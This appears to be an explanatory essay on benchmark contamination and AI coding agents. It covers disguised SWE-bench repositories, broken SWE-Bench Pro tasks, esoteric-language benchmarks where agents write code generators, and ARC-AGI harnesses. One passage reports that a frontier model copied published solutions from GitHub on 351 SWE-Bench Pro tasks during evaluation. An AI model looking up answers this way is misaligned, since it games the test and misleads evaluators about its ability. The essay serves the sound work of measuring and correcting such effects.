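The reassuring results from 2024 also don't apply to current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in recent base models (models before fine-tuning) and reports that 0.8% of GSM8k's test items had leaked into DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4.4% into MiMo-V2.5, 5.1% into Hy3-preview and 80.1% into ERNIE-5.5-Flash. For HumanEval, the range was 6.7% to 96.3%. GSM1k may no longer be a clean comparison for newer models either, since its creators promised to publish it by June 2025.

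### The same task in disguise

A disguise avoids the need to match old tasks with new ones. Chen and colleagues gave agents the tasks of SWE-bench Verified in repositories that behaved the same but looked different. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes changes at four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases it and leaves out inessential details, another checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
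- Level 2 renames the project's own folders, files, classes, functions and variables, but not Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries.
- Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file, and of methods within a class.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but does the same thing, including the bug.

SchrodingerRepo renames things consistently. For example, it might rename Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, word by word to `LedgerSuite`, and then replace `Query` with `Ledger` in every other name that contains it. The real files keep the original names. When the agent sends a command, a translator restores the real names, runs the command and disguises the output. If the agent writes code that uses `LedgerSuite`, the file on disk therefore contains `QuerySet`.

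Levels 3 and 4 do change the files. To reorder definitions, the software works out which ones Python must read before others and picks a random order that meets those constraints. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied both levels only to files or sections that the published fix changes. The rest of the repository kept its familiar order and style, so the experiment may underestimate how much these cues help.

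The disguise must not fix the bug or break anything else, so the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on every reordered or rewritten version. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. For each level, reviewers also checked 100 random tasks to confirm that the agent still had equivalent information. These checks could miss a change in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

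When the agent finishes, SchrodingerRepo compares the final files with the original repository and submits the difference as the patch. The patch contains any reordered or rewritten code as well as the agent's repair, and it succeeds if it passes the usual hidden tests.

### What the disguise cost

Chen and colleagues ran four models in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness, with a limit of 250 actions per task. They tested each task under three random disguises and averaged the scores. The table shows the results with all four levels switched on.

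| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20 → 33 (+62%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11 → 20 (+76%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46 → 100 (+116%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51 → 92 (+81%) |

The Gemini figure is not comparable with the others because that model attempted only the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage in the researchers' recall probe. Scores for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

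The researchers also tested each level separately with these three models. The next table gives the points lost.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| New order | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Renaming had by far the largest effect. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four changes together. Rewording the issue had little effect, so an evaluator who only paraphrases the tasks may miss most of the dependence on familiar material.

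Renaming takes away the benefit of knowing in general where Django keeps its code, as well as the benefit of remembering a specific fix. It also replaces names that would help even a newcomer with worse ones, such as `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries. Both effects would make the fall in scores larger than the contribution of task-specific recall.

The fall in score can also understate how much an agent relies on recall, because the agent might recognise Django from its behaviour and remember the repair despite the new names. The disguise also leaves the Python language unchanged, so it can't show how much an agent depends on fluency in Python. Measuring that requires tests in languages the model barely knows.

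### Searching instead of remembering

Most of the additional work went into finding the right code. Moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small experiments to see how the code behaved made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only about a sixth of DeepSeek's extra actions were edits or tests of a repair.

The task django-11999 shows how this works. Django can store a short code, such as "S", and display a longer label, such as "Small". For a field called `size`, it creates a method named `get_size_display()` that returns the label. The bug was that if a programmer had written their own method with this name, Django replaced it.

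In the original repository, the agent listed the files, then searched Django's database folder for names like the one in the issue and found two files. In one, it saw that Django always installed its own method without checking whether one already existed. It looked at the related code in the other file and added the missing check. The run took 37 actions.

In the disguised repository, the agent could no longer tell from the folder names where to look. It listed the Python files, explored the folder tree and searched the source code and the tests before it opened the right file. There it found the code that creates the methods, now under names like `render_size_label`. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. After 217 actions, it submitted the same patch as before.

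Without the familiar names, the agent had to search and run code to learn what those names had told it in the original repository. The harness allowed 250 actions, so the agent could use more actions without its score falling. With a limit of 100, the same run would have ended before the agent finished. A generous limit can therefore hide an agent's dependence on familiar material if researchers look only at the score.

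Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more are better at making up for lost cues, but extra searching helps only if the agent understands what it finds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most actions in the disguised repositories and lost the fewest points, but it was also the strongest model to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used almost as many actions and lost the most points, though on tasks chosen for their leakage.

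The disguise also affected performance on questions about code. On 144 questions about three repositories, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it needed 43% more actions with the disguise.

### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

If strange names make any repository harder to work in, scores should also fall on tasks the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, with the original code and the same share with the disguise. The comparison with the old tasks is

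(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

At face value, lost familiarity explains the whole fall in scores on the old tasks. The number of actions rose by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones, which supports this explanation.

This control is weaker than the calculation suggests, because the model solved few tasks and so had few to lose. On the old tasks, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportion of its 19 successes in the control is four or five tasks, or about 4 percentage points. The control has to rule out a loss of that size, but chance alone can hide it. If the disguise changed the results on ten tasks, some for the better and some for the worse, with an average net loss of 4.5, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing no net loss. If it changed the results on twenty tasks, with the same average loss, that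 chance would rise to about 21%.

The 19 solved tasks may also be unusually easy, with bugs an agent can find whatever the names are, and the control covers only one of the four models. The control makes general difficulty a less likely explanation for the fall, but a larger one with a higher success rate would be much more convincing.

Even a perfect result would not show what kind of familiarity the agent had lost. The new tasks come from other repositories, which the model may hardly know, although new repositories can reuse old code. Chen and colleagues found that the number of actions rose more in popular, long-standing repositories. A test on recent Django issues could separate familiarity with the project from familiarity with the fixes, because the model would have only the first. A fall in scores on that test would point to general knowledge of Django.

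The control also shows that comparing old and new benchmarks directly is misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.3% on the new ones, a difference of 29.5 points. Disguising the old tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points, to 35.6%. The remaining 18.3 points could come from memorised material that still helps despite the disguise, or from harder tasks or faulty tests.

### Broken tests on a new benchmark

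Faulty tests alone can cause a large fall in scores. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks on an old benchmark without any recall, and a new benchmark is equally difficult except that 30% of its tasks have tests that reject every reasonable solution. The agent will score 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, on the new benchmark. The 24-point fall could easily be mistaken for an effect of the agent no longer recalling answers.

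SWE-Bench Pro turned out to have defects on this scale. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because OpenAI's own probe had found less contamination in it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it published in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Software agents then examined each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

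Broken tasks can lower or raise a score. Some tests demanded details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour, which causes good solutions to fail. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

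This helps explain how the best model could reach 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some agents had also looked up the answers. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. The loss of 114 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, measures lookups during the test, not recall from training.

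The V2 team repaired 391 tasks and removed another 89. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name `Sample` for an application whose name could not be read, but the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app` or an error message. No agent had passed. Once the instructions said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

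The team looked at 27 such repairs to instructions. Every system had failed 18 of these tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 of the 18 afterwards. The repairs did not change what the models had memorised, so information missing from the instructions must have caused most of those failures. To check that the new instructions were sufficient, the team had an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution write a program from them, and accepted the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests.

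Some tests check for details that the task description doesn't state. A model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass them, but this only helps on old tasks, because no model can remember a fix written after its training cutoff. Even if an old and a new benchmark have the same number of such tests, the old one will still favour models with better memory. The resulting gap in scores does come from recall, but it would be smaller if the tasks were well specified.

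Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in V2. Lookups and broken tests can't explain much of that score, but recall still could. Disguising these repaired tasks would measure recall better than comparing them with a new benchmark, because their difficulty would stay nearly the same and few faulty tests would remain.

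## What happens when agents must program in languages they barely know?

Agents in disguised repositories can still rely on their fluency in Python. They lose that advantage in esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles and almost nobody uses for real work. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 ordinary programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked leading models to solve them in five esoteric languages.

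The table below describes the languages. The third column gives the number of GitHub projects that their owners had tagged with the language's name. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many. The last column gives the best score that any model reached with any kind of prompt.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
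| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer reads in any of four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the calculation | 11 | 2.5% |

The problems are not hard. The easiest twenty include adding two integers and reversing a line of text, and the hardest twenty include standard exercises such as finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. GPT-5.4 xhigh (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a setting for very long reasoning) and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 80 in Python with a single answer per problem. Two other models each missed one.

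### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of memory cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. It has no variables and no functions. The following line reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character with the resulting code:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The first comma reads a character into the current cell, `>` moves one cell to the right, and the second comma reads the next character. The part in square brackets repeats until the current cell is zero. Each repeat adds one to the left cell and subtracts one from the right cell. Then `<` moves back to the left cell and the full stop prints the result.

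This program fails to add two integers, though it looks like it should work. Given the input `5 7`, it adds the character codes for "5" (53) and the space (32), then prints character 85, the letter U. A correct program has to skip the space, convert digits to numbers, handle minus signs, carry when a sum doesn't fit in one cell, and convert the answer back to digits. The tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25.

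### One answer, then five rounds of feedback

Given the language's documentation and a single attempt, no model solved more than 5 of the 80 problems in any language. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points. Examples helped more in an earlier workshop study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), where researchers checked a model's own solutions by hand and added the correct ones to later prompts. This raised the score in Pyth, a language for very short programs, from 16.67% to 30.82%. Those examples were solutions to similar problems, and the model could already write some Pyth without them.

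Sharma and Chopra also tried refinement, with up to five revisions. After each attempt, their software ran the program on the six tests that decided the score and showed the model every input, the expected output, the actual output and any error message. This feedback was generous, since a program could have passed by printing fixed answers to the six inputs. Even so, the best result was 9 of 80 problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 xhigh in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem outside the easiest twenty in any language.

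Some of this small gain came from extra attempts. Sharma and Chopra also tried blind resampling, with eight draws per problem and no feedback. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 3 problems this way and 5 with feedback. In Befunge-98, it solved 7 this way and 9 with feedback. Two other strong models, o4-mini-high and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also solved one or two more problems with feedback in each language. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 did no better with feedback in Brainfuck and worse in Befunge-98. The pattern fits the earlier finding that weaker models make less use of feedback, but the differences are tiny. Blind resampling also used more randomness and produced eight programs per problem, while the refinement runs produced at most six.

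Every model scored zero in Whitespace under every condition. Sharma and Chopra confirmed that the models could produce the necessary characters, but found that they kept adding visible text, such as explanations, even when told not to. The paper describes the language as ignoring visible characters but also reports that the interpreter rejected programs containing them, so a strict interpreter may partly explain the zero scores.

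### The same problems with files and a shell

Models still scored low at first when given an interpreter as a tool. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Sharma and Chopra reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 12.5%. Codex could solve problems that involve processing a stream of characters, but consistently failed those that require reading and printing decimal numbers.

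Three months later, agents with newer models did far better. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the problems in a fixed order in a single session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run shell commands and test programs on inputs it chose, as often as it liked. For each problem, it could submit up to three programs to six hidden tests, and the problem counted as solved only if one program passed all six.

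The next table gives the number of problems solved in each language, the average over the four, and the same agents' published scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
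| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The best and worst agents are less than 7 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 88 points apart in the esoteric languages. The esoteric problems would spread agents out even if recall had no effect on SWE-bench scores, because dozens of them need the same few routines, such as reading and printing a number. An agent can solve all of these problems if it gets the routines right, and will fail nearly all of them if it doesn't. The wider gap alone therefore doesn't show that recall raises the weaker agents' scores on SWE-bench.

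The harness explains little of the gap. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh to OpenCode, each lost only one or two problems per language.

They also repeated every run twice, and no agent's total in any language varied by more than two problems. Opus 4.6, for example, solved 64, 63 and 64 Brainfuck problems in its three runs. If it had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its totals would typically vary by about six. So an agent probably solves much the same problems every time, and restarting whole sessions would add little.

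### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs, called generators, to produce code in the esoteric languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 instead of writing it themselves. The instructions did not suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

The following generator is an invented and much simplified example:

```python
cell = {"a": 0, "b": 1}   # which memory cell holds which number
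code, here = "", 0        # the Brainfuck so far, and the current cell

def go_to(name):
    global code, here
    steps = cell[name] - here
    code += ">" * steps if steps > 0 else "<" * -steps
    here = cell[name]

def add(source, target):
    global code
    go_to(source); code += "[-"
    go_to(target); code += "+"
    go_to(source); code += "]"
```

The command `add("b", "a")` produces `>[-<+>]`, which adds the second cell to the first. If the agent later moves `a` to cell 10, the same command produces a loop with nine arrows in each direction. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand would have to recount the arrows throughout the program, and one miscount would make it read or change the wrong cell.

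An agent's real generator has many more such commands, for copying numbers, comparing them and choosing between two actions. For each problem, the agent writes the solution with these commands, runs the Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and tests that code in the interpreter. If the result is wrong, the agent corrects the generator and regenerates the whole program. The generator's commands stay in the folder for the next problem.

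Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, in 102, 5 and 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and the model's first attempt, a 1,884-character program, failed. It then built a generator that stores each decimal digit in a separate cell and the sign in another. This produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and Opus 4.6 used the same library of commands for the rest of the session.

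Sharma and colleagues describe the failed program as handwritten. But in the excerpts they print from an Opus 4.6 session with looser rules, the failed first submission came from a simpler generator that kept each number in a single cell. That submission passed two of the six tests. The agent worked out that large numbers overflowed and negative ones had no sign, and rewrote the generator. The final program again had 24,500 characters, so both accounts may describe the same run. In either case, the agent needed a new way of representing numbers, which small edits to the failed program would not have provided.

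Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line generator before it attempted the first Whitespace problem. The generator translated readable instructions such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. An ordinary text editor can easily corrupt such invisible code.

The agents probably did not succeed by recalling exact answers. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on its tests. Brainfuck programs that print "Hello World" are common on the internet, but an agent would not find a 24,500-character program built around its own memory layout there. The agents may well have known the general method, because people have published compilers that translate other languages into Brainfuck. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh built generators with very similar structures, which could reflect shared training material or the demands of the task.

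The tests were hidden from the agents but are part of the published dataset, so the scores are reliable only if the agents did not look them up. Later models may also have been trained on the problems. Sharma and Chopra planned to add new private problems every six months from November 2026.

### From 2 problems to 79

GPT-5.4 xhigh appears in both studies, so we can follow its Brainfuck score from a single answer to a full agent.

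| Condition | Solved, out of 80 | What else changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 2 | |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 5 | Up to six programs instead of one; the model sees the scoring tests |
| Agent writing Brainfuck directly | 29 | Unlimited test runs; files kept between problems; three submissions; Codex harness; new instructions; scoring tests hidden |
| Agent free to use generators | 79 | A shell, which is useful for other things too |

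Five rounds of feedback account for 3 of the 77 additional problems, and eight independent attempts without feedback would have solved one of those 3. Switching to an agent adds 24 problems, although the agent gets less information from the scoring tests than the model in the row above did. It has to invent its own test inputs and work out the right outputs. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the unlimited runs, the notes and code kept from earlier problems, or the new instructions, which included a list of common Brainfuck patterns and mistakes.

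The instructions could matter a good deal. Sharma and Chopra print a short Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72." as a working example, whereas the reference card in the agent study lists that line as invalid. GPT-5.4 xhigh went from solving at most 2 problems in Shakespeare to solving all 80, and clearer documentation may explain some of this improvement.

The first two rows are also in doubt because, in the March version, Sharma and Chopra gave the same Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores to GPT-5.2, an older model, at a different randomness setting. They may have changed the model's name without updating the scores. The separate experiment with eight draws supports the one-shot figure, since GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems per draw, which is 2 of 80. Nothing similar confirms the score of 5 with feedback. If that score belongs to GPT-5.2, the newer model might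 have solved more, though it would need to have solved many more to change the overall conclusion.

The last step is the biggest, with 50 problems. Neither study includes the condition that would best explain it, in which a model writes a generator in a single reply and someone else runs it. If that solved most of the 80 problems, the generator would account for nearly all of the result, but if it solved only a few, the agent's test runs would be essential too.

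### Taking the generator away

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 instead of 79. Each of the lower figures is an average over two sessions. Both agents also solved many fewer problems in Befunge-98.

The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' shell, because an agent with a shell could still have run a generator. This also stopped the agents from running Python scripts to calculate the right answer for a test input or to try a program on a hundred inputs. Some of the fall must come from losing such tools. A cleaner experiment would leave the shell in place and have software reject any program that came from a generator, though this would be harder to enforce.

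GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 Brainfuck problems even without generators, whereas Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 with every tool available. The best agents are evidently also better at writing the language directly. Results in Shakespeare, whose programs consist of structured English, support this too. Sharma and colleagues report that generators did not become the main strategy there, yet GPT-5.4 xhigh solved all 80 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 70.

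The generators did not have to be in Python. When the researchers required JavaScript instead, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77. With Rust, a stricter language, they solved 55 and 79. All three languages are common in training data, so this experiment does not show that agents could manage without a familiar one.

### Advice and working code

Perhaps weaker agents don't think of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues turned the lessons from Opus 4.6's successful session into written advice for three other agents. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, test awkward inputs such as zero and negative numbers, and correct the generator instead of its output. In a second condition, the agents also received a small library of helper code, mostly from Opus 4.6. The library contained no solved problems or test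 answers.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice added at most four problems. With the code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's 64 problems in Brainfuck and overtook it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle-ranking agents could not write such code themselves, and that knowing the strategy was not enough. Consistent with this, agents in the transcripts that had read the advice often wrote a generator, but it produced faulty Brainfuck, or the agents skipped the difficult test inputs or went back to patching the output by hand.

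This explanation is convincing for Brainfuck, with one reservation. The library came from agents that had just worked through the same 80 problems, so it contains the very operations those problems need. Testing it on new problems would show how much it helps beyond those 80.

The Befunge-98 result is more puzzling. The only code in that library is a simulator, a Python program that runs Befunge-98. It doesn't generate anything, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 15 problems with advice and 64 with the simulator. The improvement may have come from better feedback, since an agent can modify a simulator to show what the program is doing at each step, or call it from a script that runs many tests at once. Sharma and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

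Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from either form of help. It has some ability to program in unfamiliar languages, since it solved 65 of the Whitespace problems unaided, but it could not combine the Brainfuck routines into working programs.

### How many test runs does an agent need?

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues limited each agent to 3, 5, 15 or 30 interpreter calls per problem and compared the results with those from unlimited calls. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 solved about 4 problems in each language at every limit.

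One-reply repair showed the same division between models that could use feedback and models that could not. An agent that writes faulty Brainfuck by hand can run it thirty times without learning which of several hundred arrows is wrong. If a generator produces the program, a wrong output often points to one faulty command, and correcting that command repairs every place the program uses it.

Many successes needed little feedback. In Opus 4.6's Brainfuck runs with a limit of 30 calls per problem, the largest group of solved problems took no more than three calls, though a few took more than ten and one took 19. The agent usually already had commands it had tested on earlier problems. A limit per problem therefore understates the feedback behind a solution, because some of that feedback came several problems earlier.

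The limits may also have been looser than they appear. They applied to the official interpreter, so an agent with a shell could run programs in its own simulator, like the Befunge-98 simulator from the helper library, and those runs would not have counted toward the limits.

Using more output tokens didn't close the gap between agents either. Opus 4.6 solved all twenty of the easiest problems in both languages with fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.6 used, and in Befunge-98 it needed about half as many. Building a library takes many tokens at first, but reduces the number needed for each later problem.

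### Are these languages hard by design?

Brainfuck's inventor wanted a language with the smallest possible compiler and did not aim to make it convenient for programmers. Even someone who knows Brainfuck well would struggle to write several thousand correct symbols without testing them. Low scores might therefore arise mainly because the languages are awkward to use, with their rarity in the training data contributing only a little.

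Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not reduce leading models' scores to single digits. They note that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing algorithms, and that models remain accurate in less common but conventional languages such as Rust. They also cite a study of mathematical functions in which scores declined gradually as the problems became more deeply nested, whereas scores in the esoteric languages drop straight to zero beyond the easiest problems. They think scarce training data is the main cause, but acknowledge that proving this would require an invented language whose difficulty stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies.

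The olympiad comparison is weak because skill at finding a proof doesn't imply skill at counting Brainfuck's arrows. Several of the cited discoveries also came from systems that tried many candidates and checked each one, rather than giving a single untested answer. Rust is a better comparison, but it has named variables and functions, which Brainfuck lacks.

In their own results, scarcer languages do not always have lower scores. Brainfuck has more than twenty times as many tagged projects as Befunge-98 but a lower best score, and Whitespace has more than Befunge-98 but a score of zero. Scarcity also cannot explain the effect of banning generators. GPT-5.4 xhigh scored 79 in Brainfuck with a generator and 29 without one, though it had seen the same amount of Brainfuck in training. It clearly understood the eight symbols well enough to solve nearly all the problems, and much of the difficulty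 lay in writing the code out by hand.

The scarcity of training examples must still matter to some extent. If the internet held millions of Brainfuck programs, models would presumably have learned to write common routines directly, as they have in Python. A new language with ordinary variables and functions but unfamiliar words would better test the effect of scarcity, because awkward notation could not explain an agent's failures.

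### What a low one-shot score can show

In March 2026, the project page for *EsoLang-Bench* presented the low scores as evidence that models rely on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". By June, two of the agents were solving most of the same problems. They used newer models than the March tests did, but GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 5 Brainfuck problems to 53 with helper code and no change of model. A conclusion about a model's reasoning ability should not depend so heavily on which tools and files the model has.

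A one-shot Brainfuck score combines at least three abilities: finding a method, knowing the language, and writing a long, fragile program without checking it. The Python results show that the models could find the methods, and the generator results show that the best of them also knew what the symbols do. That leaves the third ability, which people also lack. It matters in practice only when nobody can run the program before using it.

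The agents' high scores depend on a strategy that turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which works because the model has seen vast amounts of Python, JavaScript or Rust. Of the levels of recall, the agents drew on fluency and general methods, and there is no sign that they needed memorised answers. Whether they could cope if every available language were unfamiliar remains untested. This matters a great deal for any claim that models can reason independently of what they have practised, but it hardly matters for a company with an in-house configuration language, since its agents will have Python as well.

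A low score from an agent is stronger evidence of inability than a low one-shot score, but it isn't conclusive. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 Brainfuck problems and looked incapable of using the language until it received a few files of helper code. Haiku 4.5 solved no more than 7 problems in either Brainfuck or Befunge-98, even with unlimited test runs, written advice and the same files. That is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability, although a library designed for a weaker model might still have helped Haiku.

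## Does a better harness on unseen puzzles show generalisation?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use simple notation but strange problems, unlike the esoteric-language tests, which set ordinary exercises. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Solving it takes no language or specialist knowledge. François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now develops new versions and runs yearly competitions.

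*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of the benchmark. Each puzzle contains at least two pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second.

An invented puzzle gives three example pairs of grids. In each pair, the input contains several shapes and the output keeps only the largest. An agent can write a program for the rule it suspects, run it on the three examples and revise it until the outputs match. The examples then serve as visible tests, and the missing output for a new grid serves as the hidden test. If the largest shape happens to be leftmost in all three examples, a program that keeps the leftmost shape will also pass them, but it may fail on the new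 grid.

### What private puzzles keep out

ARC-AGI-2 has 400 public training puzzles that show people and models what to expect. The foundation tests commercial models on 120 semi-private puzzles, which could leak because it has to send them to the companies' servers. Competition results depend on a separate set of 120 private puzzles, which no commercial model receives.

A model can't recall the answer to a puzzle it has never seen, but its training can cover the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like. Developers can also generate this kind of training data in bulk. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles may resemble something in the training data. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition by solving 24%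 of the private puzzles, made heavy use of artificial puzzles.

Some evidence suggests that commercial models have also learned the format. ARC files store each colour as a digit. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, as ARC does. ARC Prize (2025) concludes that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, but can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

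The model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles alone, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. But a model that recognises ARC from bare grids of digits may also draw on rules that are common in ARC puzzles. Knowledge of these rules falls between cues and general methods, because it helps with many ARC puzzles but with little else.

### Loops on the older puzzles

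In late 2025 the foundation verified a refinement harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. Poetiq reported similar improvements with Claude Opus 4.5, so the harness was not tailored to one model. However, the foundation described all the refinement harnesses it had seen as domain-specific.

The harness also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro could have made about 38 separate attempts at each puzzle for the same money, using the examples to help choose among them. Without a comparison at equal cost, we can't tell how much of the 23-point gain came from feedback. The 31% baseline also included some refinement, because these models revise their reasoning before they answer. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

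CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, is a better test of refinement without recall. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and revises its answer up to 16 times, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

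CompressARC solves some unseen puzzles and can't have memorised any answers, so repeated adjustment to a few examples is sometimes enough. But its designers knew the benchmark and built the network for it, so a system's design can contain knowledge of a benchmark even when its weights don't.

Scores have since risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, the winner of this year's competition, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Memorised answers can't explain the winning score, though contestants had well over a year to prepare for the format.

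### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The games outside the public set are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did before.

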